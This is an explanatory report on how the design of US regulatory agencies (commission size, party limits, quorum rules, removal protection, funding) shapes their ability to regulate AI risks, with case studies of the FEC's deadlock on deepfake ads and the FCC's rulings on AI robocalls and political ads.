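# How the design of regulatory agencies affects their ability to govern fast-moving AI risks

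## What are the parts of an agency's design, and what does AI demand of a regulator?

A regulatory agency is a public body that makes and enforces binding rules in one field, such as air pollution, broadcasting or nuclear power. In the United States, Congress creates each agency by statute, grants it powers and leaves it to work out the details. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) gives the usual reason, which is that a legislature responsible for every area of policy lacks the specialists and resources to settle every technical question. In the same statute, Congress decides who will run the agency, how they reach decisions and who can dismiss them. Together these choices make up the agency's design.

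In *Regulatory Design Choices for AI*, Huq (2026) divides the choices facing governments that want binding AI rules into three questions: what the law targets (computing power, data or models), who regulates, and what legal form the rules take. Agency design belongs mostly to the second question, which Huq considers less studied than the third.

The American model of the regulatory commission dates from 1887, when Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to oversee the railways. Reformers wanted experts to make the decisions, and they gave commissioners fixed terms and reserved seats for both parties to shield them from outside pressure. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, trace how the justification for these features changed. During the New Deal of the 1930s, supporters began to defend them as protection from the president.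 By the 1960s, critics had found the same faults in the commissions as in ordinary departments, including regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. Some of them proposed more presidential control as a remedy.

People usually call an agency "independent" if the law tried to stop the president from firing its leaders without cause. Datla and Revesz checked the statutes of 81 federal agencies for seven features that lawyers associate with independence, and found none that all the agencies called independent share. They conclude that independence is a matter of degree, and that Congress combines the features largely as it chooses.

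### The choices Congress makes

An agency can have one head or several. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a single administrator, who can decide alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, is a multi-member commission whose five members decide by vote. Datla and Revesz credit groups with better-informed decisions and steadier policy, but also note what an earlier scholar called the "slowness inherent in group action". In 2011 senators blocked President Obama's nominee to lead the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, partly because they wanted a board instead of a single director. They said a board would write more balanced and predictable rules. Datla and Revesz point out that a board might also take longer or fail to agree, which would have helped opponents of the bureau's future rules.

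If a commission leads the agency, Congress must decide how many members it has and how many may come from one party. *Statutory Characteristics and Current Configurations of Independent Commissions* (Bednar, 2018) compared 24 federal commissions and found that each had three to seven members, most often five. Nineteen of the 24 had a limit on members from one party. For example, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) five seats and allowed one party no more than three (*42 USC 7171*). That makes FERC a majority commission, meaning the president's party can normally hold most of the seats. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, is an evenly split commission. It has six seats and allows each party three, so a decision needs votes from both sides. Only one other commission in Bednar's set, the US International Trade Commission, had an even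 number of seats.

A commission's voting threshold is the number of members who must agree before it can act. The default threshold is low. In a 1967 case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, the Supreme Court held that a majority of those lawfully sitting was enough, even though that meant two commissioners out of five. Congress can set a higher threshold. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, needs five of its seven members to approve certain emergency loans. If neither side reaches the threshold, the vote fails and the commission is deadlocked.

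The other number is the quorum, the minimum number of members who must be in office or present before the commission may act. At some commissions, the quorum shrinks as seats fall empty. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, one remaining director can form a quorum. Of the 18 commissions in Bednar's set without such a rule, at least ten had lost their quorum for 30 days or more since 2000. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between unions and employers, tried to avoid this in 2007. Two of its four members were about to leave, so the board handed its powers to a group of three, including one of the departing members. The remaining two kept deciding cases for more than two years. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that two members could not act as the board in this way. The problem has since grown, and the Partnership for Public Service's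 *Dismantling Independence* describes boards that cannot function because of firings by President Trump and resignations.

In Bednar's set of commissions, terms of office ran from three to 14 years, with a median of five and a half. Seventeen of the commissions had staggered terms, which expire at different times, so a new president inherits members whom earlier presidents chose. Federal Reserve governors have the longest terms, at 14 years, with one expiring every two years. Long terms let members learn the subject and teach it to newcomers. Datla and Revesz add that long terms raise the risk that members come to depend on staff or that interest groups capture them.

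Removal protection limits the reasons for which a president may dismiss an official. The FTC's statute allows removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss FTC commissioners without such a reason. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the ruling left similar protections at other agencies in doubt, though not those of the Federal Reserve. These design choices also interact. Eight of Bednar's commissions had party limits but no removal protection. Bednar thought this combination strange because a president could fire the other party's firmest members and replace them with more pliable ones from that party. An article in the National Law Review argues that, after *Slaughter*, party limits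 and staggered terms may also be open to challenge.

Funding is a less visible form of control. Most agencies depend on Congress for their budgets, and Sharma and Rozenshtein describe many as chronically short of funds. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, instead charges the companies it oversees. Fees free an agency from the yearly budget fight but make it depend on the companies it regulates. The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank on technology and national security, suggests fees to cover part of an AI regulator's costs, and warns that a regulator that relies on them may have a reason to please those who pay.

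Congress can also place an agency inside or outside a department. FERC is part of the Department of Energy, but its own commission makes its decisions. The Special Competitive Studies Project compared three places to put an AI regulator. A standalone agency would gather expertise in one place, but would cost the most to set up and take longer to start. An office in an existing body, such as the Department of Commerce, could use that body's lawyers and legal powers, but would probably take on its habits too. A unit in the White House could coordinate other regulators but could not regulate companies directly.

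An agency's powers matter at least as much as who leads it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can write rules, license reactors, inspect them, fine operators and issue emergency orders that take effect immediately. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, by contrast, publishes technical standards, including AI guidance, but cannot compel a company to follow them or to disclose its records.

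### How a binding rule comes about

Most binding federal rules go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The procedure is much the same for a single administrator and a commission, except that commissioners have to vote.

1. The agency identifies the statute that gives it authority over the subject and drafts a proposal.
2. It publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
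3. Companies, researchers, consumer groups and anyone else who wishes send written comments.
4. The agency reads the comments, answers the significant points and changes the text where it accepts them.
5. It publishes the final rule, with its reasons and the date on which the rule takes effect.

Opponents can then sue. Sharma and Rozenshtein expect more such suits now that the Supreme Court has overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Formal rulemaking, a much rarer procedure, requires a hearing that resembles a trial. An agency in a hurry can skip the comment stage by issuing an interpretive rule, which states how the agency reads existing law but creates no new legal duty.

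### Four tests: speed, durability, legitimacy and resistance to capture

Speed is the simplest of the four to measure. It is the number of days from when an agency learns of a danger, or Congress directs it to act, until a binding rule or order takes effect. The number of rules an agency publishes in a year is a poor measure of speed because many rules are trivial.

Durability means that a rule outlasts the government that made it. One way to measure it is to count how many of the rules an agency issued under one president remain in force, and how many the agency still enforces, some years after the other party wins the White House. In a field like AI, the text of a rule also needs to change over time. For example, an agency should keep the duty to test a dangerous model but probably update the list of tests. Sharma and Rozenshtein count the power to amend or repeal rules as an advantage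 agencies have over courts, which precedent binds more tightly.

Legitimacy is the degree to which the public, the losing party and the regulated companies accept the agency's right to decide. Surveys that separate the answers by party measure it most directly, although many people may never have heard of the agency. Votes that cross party lines and rules that companies obey without suing are weaker signs of legitimacy.

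Capture is the hardest to establish. Researchers can count officials who come from the industry or leave for it, compare the final rule with what companies asked for in their comments, and track penalties over time. None of this proves capture, because a company's objection may be correct and a former industry employee may know where to look for problems.

These aims conflict in practice. An EPA administrator can adopt a rule quickly because no colleagues have to agree, but the next administrator can start repealing it just as easily, which makes the rule less durable. The comment stage helps legitimacy by giving outsiders a say, but it takes time. The Special Competitive Studies Project found a tradeoff in staffing. Permanent civil servants have fewer conflicts of interest but can lose touch with what companies are building, while experts on loan from those companies bring current knowledge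 but may take a competitor's secrets back to their employers.

### Why AI strains a regulator

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons why the most capable general-purpose models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and even the developer may miss them. A developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. Models also spread, and people who download a published model or steal a copy can remove its safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet seem to have abilities that threatened public safety on a large scale.

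That judgement was soon out of date. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, whose page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the best model solved about 5% of the problems when Epoch launched the benchmark's top tier in July 2025, and Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 97.6% for the new model. Epoch had corrected 12 problems and dropped seven between the two results, so the tests were not quite the same, but those changes explain little of the rise.

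Mathematical ability is only an indirect measure of danger. OpenAI also tested whether its models could turn software flaws from the previous three months into working attacks. Its previous leading model scored 5.5%, and Astra scored 39.0%. Expert testers found that Astra, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing in well-defended web browsers. A regulator who had drafted a rule around the older model's limits would have had to redraft it after one release.

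The same announcement shows how much a regulator would have to rely on the companies. OpenAI built the test of recent flaws, ran it, and judged the result against a danger threshold it had set itself. Outside benchmarks are not fully independent either. Epoch discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Few firms work at this level, and OpenAI's tables compare Astra only with its own earlier model and with models from Anthropic and Google. Research on how to regulate these firms also relies on their staff. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, eight of whom listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm.

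Sharma and Rozenshtein think agencies are unlikely to match the salaries that draw specialists to AI companies. Much of what a regulator needs to know, including how developers train their models and what data they use, is also a trade secret, so an agency without the power to demand documents would have to wait for whistleblowers. And after an agency has spent years learning to examine these systems, a change of administration may bring in a leader who doesn't want to examine them.

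Anderljung and colleagues argued that a regulator needs safety standards it can revise quickly, a legal right to see what frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) are doing, and the means to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. An agency can revise standards faster if its leaders can decide without long negotiation. To see what developers are doing, it needs investigative powers and enough money to hire people who can understand company records. The case for licences is that no agency can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the regulator has to act on that danger before release.

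## What happens when a regulator is split evenly between two parties?

Congress created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, to enforce the law on how candidates, parties and outside groups raise and spend money in federal elections. In 2023 and 2024 its members had to decide whether to write rules for AI-generated campaign ads, which adds a case on AI to its fifty years of votes on other matters.

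### Four votes out of six

The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six votes to make or repeal a rule, hold a hearing, open an investigation, approve a penalty, go to court or issue an advisory opinion, which tells a campaign whether something it plans to do is legal (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*).

The threshold stays at four votes even when seats are empty. When all six members are in office, three from each party, a motion needs at least one vote from each party. When only four members are left, all four have to agree. Three members can't take any of the actions on Garrett's list, even if they all agree. The law caps each party at three seats but doesn't reserve the other three for its rival. An independent could therefore break ties in theory, but the one recent independent, Steven Walther, usually voted with the Democrats.

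The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Election Commission* (2015) explains that a serious enforcement case needs four votes at several stages. After someone files a complaint and the accused has had a chance to reply, four commissioners must find "reason to believe" that a violation occurred before staff can investigate. Four must later find probable cause, four must approve any settlement, and four must authorise a lawsuit if settlement talks fail. A case that gets fewer than four votes at any stage goes no further, and the commissioners usually vote to close the file. A five-year statute of limitations runs throughout this process.

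Deadlock can even block a settlement after the accused party has paid the penalty. In 2008 the campaign of Arjinderpal Sekhon, a former congressional candidate, had agreed to a civil penalty and sent the FEC a cheque. The commissioners then split 3–3 on the agreement, and the FEC had to return the money.

### How often do the commissioners deadlock?

Published figures on deadlock range from under 5% to over 90% because people count different things over different periods. A tie is a vote with equal numbers on each side, such as 3–3 or 2–2. A split vote is any vote in which no position gets four votes, including ties and results like 3–2. The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)* (2009) found 24 deadlocked enforcement cases in one year, of which 17 were ties and seven were other splits.

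The highest figures come from *Supplemental Responses*, which the FEC's Republican members, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, gave Congress in 2023. *Supplemental Responses* covers 451 closed cases that the commissioners had discussed in private executive sessions since April 2019. It also gives results that include another 168 cases, which at least four commissioners had settled in a single vote without such a discussion.

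| Period | What the count covers | Share deadlocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | Enforcement cases | 4.6% | A study cited by the Congressional Research Service |
| July 2008–June 2009 | 183 enforcement cases | 13.1% | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2008–June 2009 | The same cases plus 224 late-filing fines and mediated cases | 5.9% | Congressional Research Service |
| 2014 | Enforcement cases closed that year | 24.4% | Congressional Research Service |
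| April 2019–April 2023 | 451 cases discussed in executive session, at least one split vote | 64% | Cooksey and colleagues |
| April 2019–April 2023 | 619 cases, at least one split vote | 46.7% | Cooksey and colleagues |
| April 2019–April 2023 | 451 cases discussed in executive session, every substantive vote split | 14% | Cooksey and colleagues |
| April 2019–April 2023 | 619 cases, every substantive vote split | 10.3% | Cooksey and colleagues |

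Cooksey and colleagues argued that the 64% figure exaggerates the problem because commissioners often propose motions they expect to lose, either to record their position or to find out who supports it, and then agree on something else. They also noted that cases reach executive session only if someone has disagreed at the start. Both points are fair. The commission can split once in a case and still impose a penalty, so the 10–14% of cases in which every substantive vote split is a better guide to how often the members failed to decide anything.

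Small changes in the definition of a deadlock can change these numbers a lot. Congress had asked about votes with fewer than four members in favour. That definition counts a 2–4 defeat as a deadlock, even though four members have decided the question. In the first four months of 2023, 50% of cases had a deadlocked vote if such defeats are excluded and 91% if they are included.

Counting individual votes instead of cases gives a lower rate of ties, because most cases involve several votes and the commissioners agree on many of them. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, and David Keating write in the Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?* that ties are usually less than 5% of substantive votes and rarely rise to between 20% and 30%. Both work for the Institute for Free Speech, which defends the FEC's design. But a yearly table from Public Citizen (2015), an advocacy group that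 is one of the agency's harshest critics, gives almost the same average. It lists 235 split votes among 4,880 enforcement votes between 2003 and 2014, or 4.8%.

That average obscures a sharp rise in split votes, from about 1% of votes in 2003–2007 to about 16% in 2008–2014, by Public Citizen's count. The share rose partly because the commissioners took only about a quarter as many votes a year in the later period, but the number of split votes also rose, from about eight a year to 28. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission Nomination Background* (2022) summarises research on votes from 1990 to 2018, which also found agreement in most votes but more deadlocks since 2009, often with the parties voting as blocs.

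The trend may have reversed after that. Four new members joined in 2020. According to Cooksey and colleagues, every substantive vote split in 24% of cases in the last nine months of 2019, compared with 13% in 2022. The agency's design did not change over that period, so its members must account for much of the difference.

The percentages also count a late report and a major legal dispute equally. The Congressional Research Service found no deadlocks in 2008–09 in the FEC's programme of fines for late filings or in its mediated cases. The deadlocks came in harder cases, including several about whether groups that spent heavily on elections had to register as political committees and disclose their finances. The commissioners did not deadlock on any of the four rules they voted on that year, but the Congressional Research Service cautioned that they may have put off votes on proposals without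 four supporters, which a count of tied votes would miss.

Deadlock can also affect how the agency is run. The FEC had no general counsel, its top lawyer, for more than two years from July 2013, reportedly because the commissioners could not agree on one. Total penalties fell below $600,000 in 2014, the lowest annual total in at least 15 years. Critics blamed weak enforcement, though the Congressional Research Service noted that better compliance could also explain the drop.

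A 3–3 vote at the Federal Election Commission leaves the law unchanged, but campaigns still draw conclusions from it. The New York Times, as quoted by Political Wire (2014), described a growing body of "unofficial law" after more than 200 split votes in six years. Republican commissioners had shown which rules they would not enforce, and campaigns could plan around that. Some election lawyers, however, think a tie settles nothing. A campaign that is willing to treat a tie as permission can therefore gain an advantage over a more cautious one.

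### The deepfake petitions

The FEC's commissioners had disagreed about new technology before AI. In November 2013 they deadlocked on a request to use bitcoin in campaigns, according to Roll Call's *With New Commissioners, FEC Deadlocks on Bitcoins and Tea Party Opinions* (2013). A year later they tied on party lines over political videos on the internet. The tie left online videos free of many reporting requirements that applied to broadcast ads, The Washington Times (2014) reported.

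In May 2023 Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to regulate deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. The group feared that campaigns would use them to show opponents doing or saying things they never had. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023) reported that the commissioners voted 3–3 on 22 June. The petition therefore failed before they had considered the content of a rule. Public Citizen complained that the agency had refused to take comments on the idea.

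Public Citizen filed a second petition on 13 July 2023. This time the commissioners agreed unanimously, on 10 August, to ask for comments, and they received more than 2,000. They declined to start a rulemaking on 19 September 2024, 434 days after the second petition and 47 days before the presidential election. The Federal Communications Commission, where one party can hold a majority, had already ruled on AI voices in robocalls.

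The FEC issued an interpretive rule about the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" instead of writing a new rule. The ban is narrow. It prohibits candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for an opponent or another party in a way that damages them, and it prohibits anyone from pretending to represent a candidate or party to raise money. The FEC's summary, *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), explains that the ban is "technology neutral", so it applies to AI just as it does to forged signatures or altered documents. The commission would decide individual cases as they came up.

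This clarified the existing ban but added no new duty. The ban already applied if a campaign made a fake video of its opponent and published it as if the opponent's campaign had released it. As the FEC's Republican chairman read it, the ban generally does not apply if the campaign puts its own name on an attack ad containing the same video. Public Citizen had wanted the FEC to treat deliberately false AI content as fraud unless the ad clearly disclosed that it was fake.

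In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, Cooksey argued that the FEC lacked the authority Public Citizen said it had. He reasoned that Congress had banned impersonation, not lying, and that several bills then before Congress would have given the agency that authority. He added that the FEC had no technical expertise in AI and little evidence to work from, having never handled an enforcement case or advisory opinion about it. He warned that a badly drafted rule could discourage useful tools and burden campaigns with little money the most. He also thought a court would probably strike down a special rule for AI ads as a restriction on political speech.

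Two Democratic commissioners explained their support for the interpretive rule in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024), calling it a "small piece of the puzzle" that gave campaigns clarity before the election. They credited two Republican colleagues, Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor, with helping to bring it about. They wanted Congress to pass broader laws and noted that more than a dozen states had acted that year. They also doubted that any disclosure rule would stop foreign governments or other hostile actors, who they expected would ignore it.

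Cooksey's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Public Citizen itself accepted that a rule under the existing law could not cover fake ads by outside groups, because the first part of the ban does not apply to them. A different voting system would not have changed the statute. His point about evidence has weakened since 2024, when he could cite the petition's admission that careful viewers could still spot the flaws in a deepfake. By June 2026, the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) described campaigns using imitations that were "almost indistinguishable" from real voices and likenesses. More than 30 states had passed laws on such ads by then, but there was still no federal rule.

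The even split explains only part of this outcome. It caused the failure in June 2023, when three members wanted to proceed and three did not. A commission with a Democratic majority might have opened a rulemaking that summer, but it would then have had to finish the rule and defend it in court against the objections about authority and free speech that Cooksey raised. Because they needed votes from both parties, the members eventually agreed on a statement of what the law already meant, which did little about the problem in the petition.

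### Nineteen months without a quorum

The four-vote rule also means that a few departures can shut the commission down. Before 2025 this had happened three times, for about six months in 2008, nine months in 2019–20 and nearly six months later in 2020.

The departures that led to the fourth shutdown began in January 2025, when Cooksey resigned to work for Vice President Vance. President Trump dismissed the Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, at the end of that month, although she and several Democratic senators disputed his right to do so. Dickerson left when his term ended on 30 April, leaving three members, and the commission lost its quorum on 1 May, according to the agency's court filing (FEC, 2026). Trainor resigned in October, leaving two Democrats, Lindenbaum and Broussard.

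Campaign finance law stayed in force. Staff could still publish campaigns' financial reports and answer general questions, and the Justice Department could still prosecute crimes. But the FEC could not open an investigation, approve a penalty or make a rule. A procedure the commissioners adopted in 2007 for such gaps lets the remaining members approve educational guides, some staff appointments and other routine business, but not with votes from only one party. According to Garrett, the departure of the last Republican appears to have triggered that restriction for the first time.

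The FEC still lacked a quorum during the midterm elections of November 2026. Its weekly digest, *Week of July 20* (2026), listed no meetings but announced that a Republican committee in Placer County, California, had asked whether it could accept certain funds from the county elections office. The request was numbered 2026-01, which suggests that it was the first of the year. The FEC invited comments on it but had too few members to issue an opinion. That same month, a Republican and a Democratic member of the House asked the agency for help with artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). The FEC had too few commissioners to vote on a rule.

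President Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, about nine months after the FEC lost its quorum. The Senate held no hearing until 17 November. By then, former Republican commissioners had urged the Senate's leader to hurry, warning that Democrats, who take control of the Senate early in 2027, could otherwise block the nominees "indefinitely", according to Greenwood's *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (2026). On 1 December a committee approved both nominees on a party-line vote and sent them to the full Senate, where Republicans still held 53 seats. In *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026), Greenwood thought confirmation likely.

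The nominees would join an agency that has lost many experienced staff and has more than 300 cases waiting, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit. If confirmed, they would bring the commission to two Republicans and two Democrats, so every important decision would need all four votes. If one commissioner resigned, the commission would lose its quorum again.

This fragility comes from combining a fixed vote threshold with vacancies that nobody has to fill, not from the even split itself. Members may stay on after their six-year terms until a successor arrives, but the law sets no deadline for the president to nominate one. Congress could lower the threshold as seats empty, while still requiring a vote from each party. That would let a short-handed commission keep working, though it could still deadlock, and it would not help a commission whose remaining members all came from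 one party.

### Does the case for an even split carry over to AI safety?

Supporters of the even split accept deadlock in order to prevent partisan enforcement. The FEC investigates the parties' own candidates and donors, and a commission controlled by one party could target the other before an election. Hunter (2019), in *Statement of Caroline C. Hunter*, told Congress that legislators who had just seen a president abuse the government's powers for political gain designed the FEC to prevent such abuse. Hunter, then a Republican commissioner, also argued that most of the agency's work deals with political speech, so when commissioners cannot agree that someone broke the law, the speaker should win. Members of both parties have feared one-party control. Smith and Keating quote Alan Cranston, a Democratic senator who warned during the original debate that "future imperial Presidents" could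 use the agency for harassment.

Many critics want the FEC to have an odd number of seats. Bills in 2009, 2015 and 2021 would have replaced its six members with three or five. Weintraub instead blamed colleagues, telling Congress in 2019 that some commissioners opposed the law they were supposed to enforce, as NationofChange's *Federal Election Commission lays bare internal conflicts and challenges in letters to Congress* (2019) reported. The law professor Dan Tokaji accepts that the FEC deadlocks on critical questions but thinks an odd number would let the stronger party use the law against its rival. In an abstract posted on the Election Law Blog, he proposes that federal courts break the ties.

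In 2025, the defenders gained unexpected support when two of the best-known critics of deadlock came to prefer an FEC that did nothing to one that the other party might control. Trevor Potter and Adav Noti, who lead the Campaign Legal Center, had both called for an odd number of commissioners. After President Trump returned to office, they argued that Congress should leave the FEC without a quorum, because the president might turn it on political opponents. Smith and Keating called this hypocrisy, and pointed out that a president limited to three Republicans could not find a fourth vote to punish Democrats.

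This reasoning is much weaker for AI safety. A rule that makes a frontier developer test a model for dangerous abilities does not decide which party can raise money or which candidate may run an ad, and the developers are companies rather than the commissioners' political rivals. An agency that licenses models could still abuse its power for partisan ends, by threatening a company whose chatbot gave answers the governing party disliked or going easy on one whose owners donated to that party. But a law can deal with much of that danger by limiting what the agency may consider and letting companies appeal to a court, without giving each party a veto over every safety decision.

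Deadlocks would persist even if a regulator's work did not affect the parties' own interests. In every tied or split enforcement case of 2008–09, Democratic commissioners voted for more enforcement and Republicans for less, whether the case concerned a Republican senator's campaign or the committee that helps elect House Democrats. Smith and Keating argue from this pattern that commissioners disagree about the law and are not just protecting their friends. If that is right, an evenly split AI commission could deadlock whenever the parties disagreed about how strictly to regulate companies, even with no election at stake.

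A tie would also have different consequences at an AI regulator. At the FEC, it usually means that the government leaves someone's political speech alone, which Hunter considers the right result in a close case. A tie over an emergency order against a dangerous model would leave the model in use. Congress could reverse this by requiring a licence before release, so that a 3–3 vote kept the model off the market. But then either party could hold up even a harmless release and demand concessions for its votes. An even split favours whatever happens without a decision, so Congress would have to choose that default as carefully as the number of seats.

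The best argument for splitting an AI regulator evenly is that people may accept rules more easily when both parties support them. Lindenbaum and Broussard hoped that their agreement with Republican colleagues would be a model for others working on AI, because deepfakes can hurt candidates of either party. According to one analysis quoted by the Congressional Research Service, some people would see every FEC action as illegitimate without the even split. That concern makes the most sense for AI rules that directly affect politics, such as rules on deepfakes in campaign ads or limits on what chatbots may tell voters. It is a weaker reason to require votes from both parties before an inspector can ask a company for its test results.

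An evenly split agency can still do some work without much argument. The FEC's programme for late filings had 162 cases in 2008–09 and no deadlocks, because there was little to dispute about whether a report had arrived on time. An AI law could similarly have staff apply a fixed fine for a missed incident report or an overdue safety document. Commissioners would be most likely to split over whether a new model is too dangerous to release, because that decision takes much more judgement.

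## Do commissions with a majority for the president's party act faster?

A commission with an odd number of seats can decide questions that divide the parties, because one side has enough votes to win. In July 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and television services, voted 3–2 to propose a rule on AI in political ads. The Federal Election Commission had tied 3–3 on deepfakes a year earlier. But the FCC never finished its rule. The FCC acted on AI voices in phone calls in less than three weeks, but all five commissioners supported that decision, so it did not depend on a party majority.

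### Three votes out of five

The FCC is a majority commission with five seats, and one party may hold up to three of them. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) treats the FCC as the typical commission with a party limit.

The chair has more power than the other commissioners. The president picks the chair from among them, and the chair usually decides what they vote on and when. A chair who opposes a rule can prevent a vote by not circulating a draft. The plan for political ads began on 22 May 2024, when the chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, sent her colleagues a draft (FCC, 2024). Commissioners can vote at a public meeting or in writing, which is called voting "on circulation".

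Commissioners who lose a vote can publish a dissent. The dissent does not stop the decision, but companies can use its arguments when they sue, and Congress can learn from it what the majority is doing. According to Feinstein and Hemel, some legal scholars defend limits on how many commissioners can come from one party mainly because minority members can warn legislators when the president's appointees depart from what Congress wanted.

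If one of the majority's three seats on a five-member commission is vacant, the commission can tie 2–2 and works much like an evenly split one. The FCC had two Democrats and two Republicans from January 2021 until September 2023, when the Senate confirmed a third Democrat, Anna Gomez. Smaller commissions have less room for vacancies. *Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008) reports that the three-member Consumer Product Safety Commission could not issue new rules in 2007 after President Bush's nominee for chair withdrew and the seat stayed vacant.

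### AI voices in phone calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a fake version of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the primary and "save" their votes for November. Rosenworcel announced a response on 31 January, according to the law firm Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*. The commissioners adopted it on 2 February. They published it on 8 February as *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), and it took effect the same day, 18 days after the calls.

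The FCC had already done much of the work before the fake Biden call. In November 2023 it opened an inquiry under the same title (2023) and suggested that existing law covered cloned voices. The comment period closed on 16 January, five days before the call. By then 26 state attorneys general had asked the FCC to confirm that reading. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) connects Rosenworcel's proposal to the New Hampshire calls and these comments. The FCC took 84 days to act, counting from the start of the inquiry.

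The FCC saved the most time by issuing a declaratory ruling, which, like an interpretive rule, applies existing law, so the commissioners could skip the comment stage. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to receive them. Congress did not define those words. The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking, and a federal appeals court had described the term similarly in 2023. Nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed this reading.

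The Federal Election Commission took more than a year to issue its interpretive rule on deepfakes, but the Federal Communications Commission's statute was better worded for the problem because it covers any artificial voice, whoever is calling.

Robocalls can legally use AI voices if the caller follows the same restrictions as for any other artificial voice. The law firm Wiley explained this in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), correcting some headlines that said such calls were now illegal. Callers need consent and must say who is responsible for the call, and telemarketers must offer a way to opt out. The FCC's ruling made it easier for state attorneys general to sue callers who ignore these duties, but it did not require anyone to disclose that a voice was AI-generated.

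A duty of that kind needed a new rule. On 7 August 2024, the commissioners voted to propose rules for AI-generated calls. The FCC's notice (2024) records no dissent, though one commissioner agreed only in part. A summary appeared in the Federal Register on 10 September, which started a 30-day comment period. Seven months after the ruling on AI voices, the FCC was still collecting comments on the next step, even though its members largely agreed.

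A later majority can also loosen the restrictions. In October 2026 the FCC, now under Republican control, invited comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organisations make unsolicited artificial-voice calls to mobile phones. Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the commissioners could rule as early as the end of that month, days before the midterm elections.

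### The rule on political ads

Rosenworcel's other AI proposal would have created a new duty from the start. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2024), radio and television stations, along with cable and satellite companies that show their own programmes, would have had to disclose AI-generated content in political ads, both on air and in their public files on political advertising. The proposal covered ads about issues as well as candidates, and it did not ban or restrict AI content.

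On 10 July, the FCC's commissioners approved the proposal to require advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, 49 days after Rosenworcel circulated the draft. The three Democrats voted in favour and the two Republicans voted against. Nextgov's *FCC proposes requiring advertisers to disclose AI in political ads* (2024) reported that the Republicans warned the FCC might interfere with the Federal Election Commission's own work on AI. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), Carr also objected to the timing, accusing the majority of echoing a Democratic Party initiative to control political speech just before an election.

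The majority had little control over the timing. The FCC did not release the text until 25 July and declined to explain the delay, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024). The comment period ended on 19 September, 120 days after Rosenworcel circulated the draft and 47 days before the election. In those 47 days, the staff would have had to answer the comments and write a final rule, the commissioners to vote again, and stations to change how they accept ads. The proposal set no date for a final decision.

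Donald Trump won the election and made Carr chairman in January 2025. Carr could now stop the proposal without a vote because he controlled the agenda. The FCC has not issued a final rule. *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reported that in December 2025 Carr announced a different plan, a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

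The same five people voted on all three AI measures in 2024, which makes the cases useful to compare. They finished the measure that was based on an existing duty. The three Democrats could start a disputed rule over Republican objections, but they still had to go through the comment process, and they lost their majority before finishing the rule.

### How long does a new president wait for a majority?

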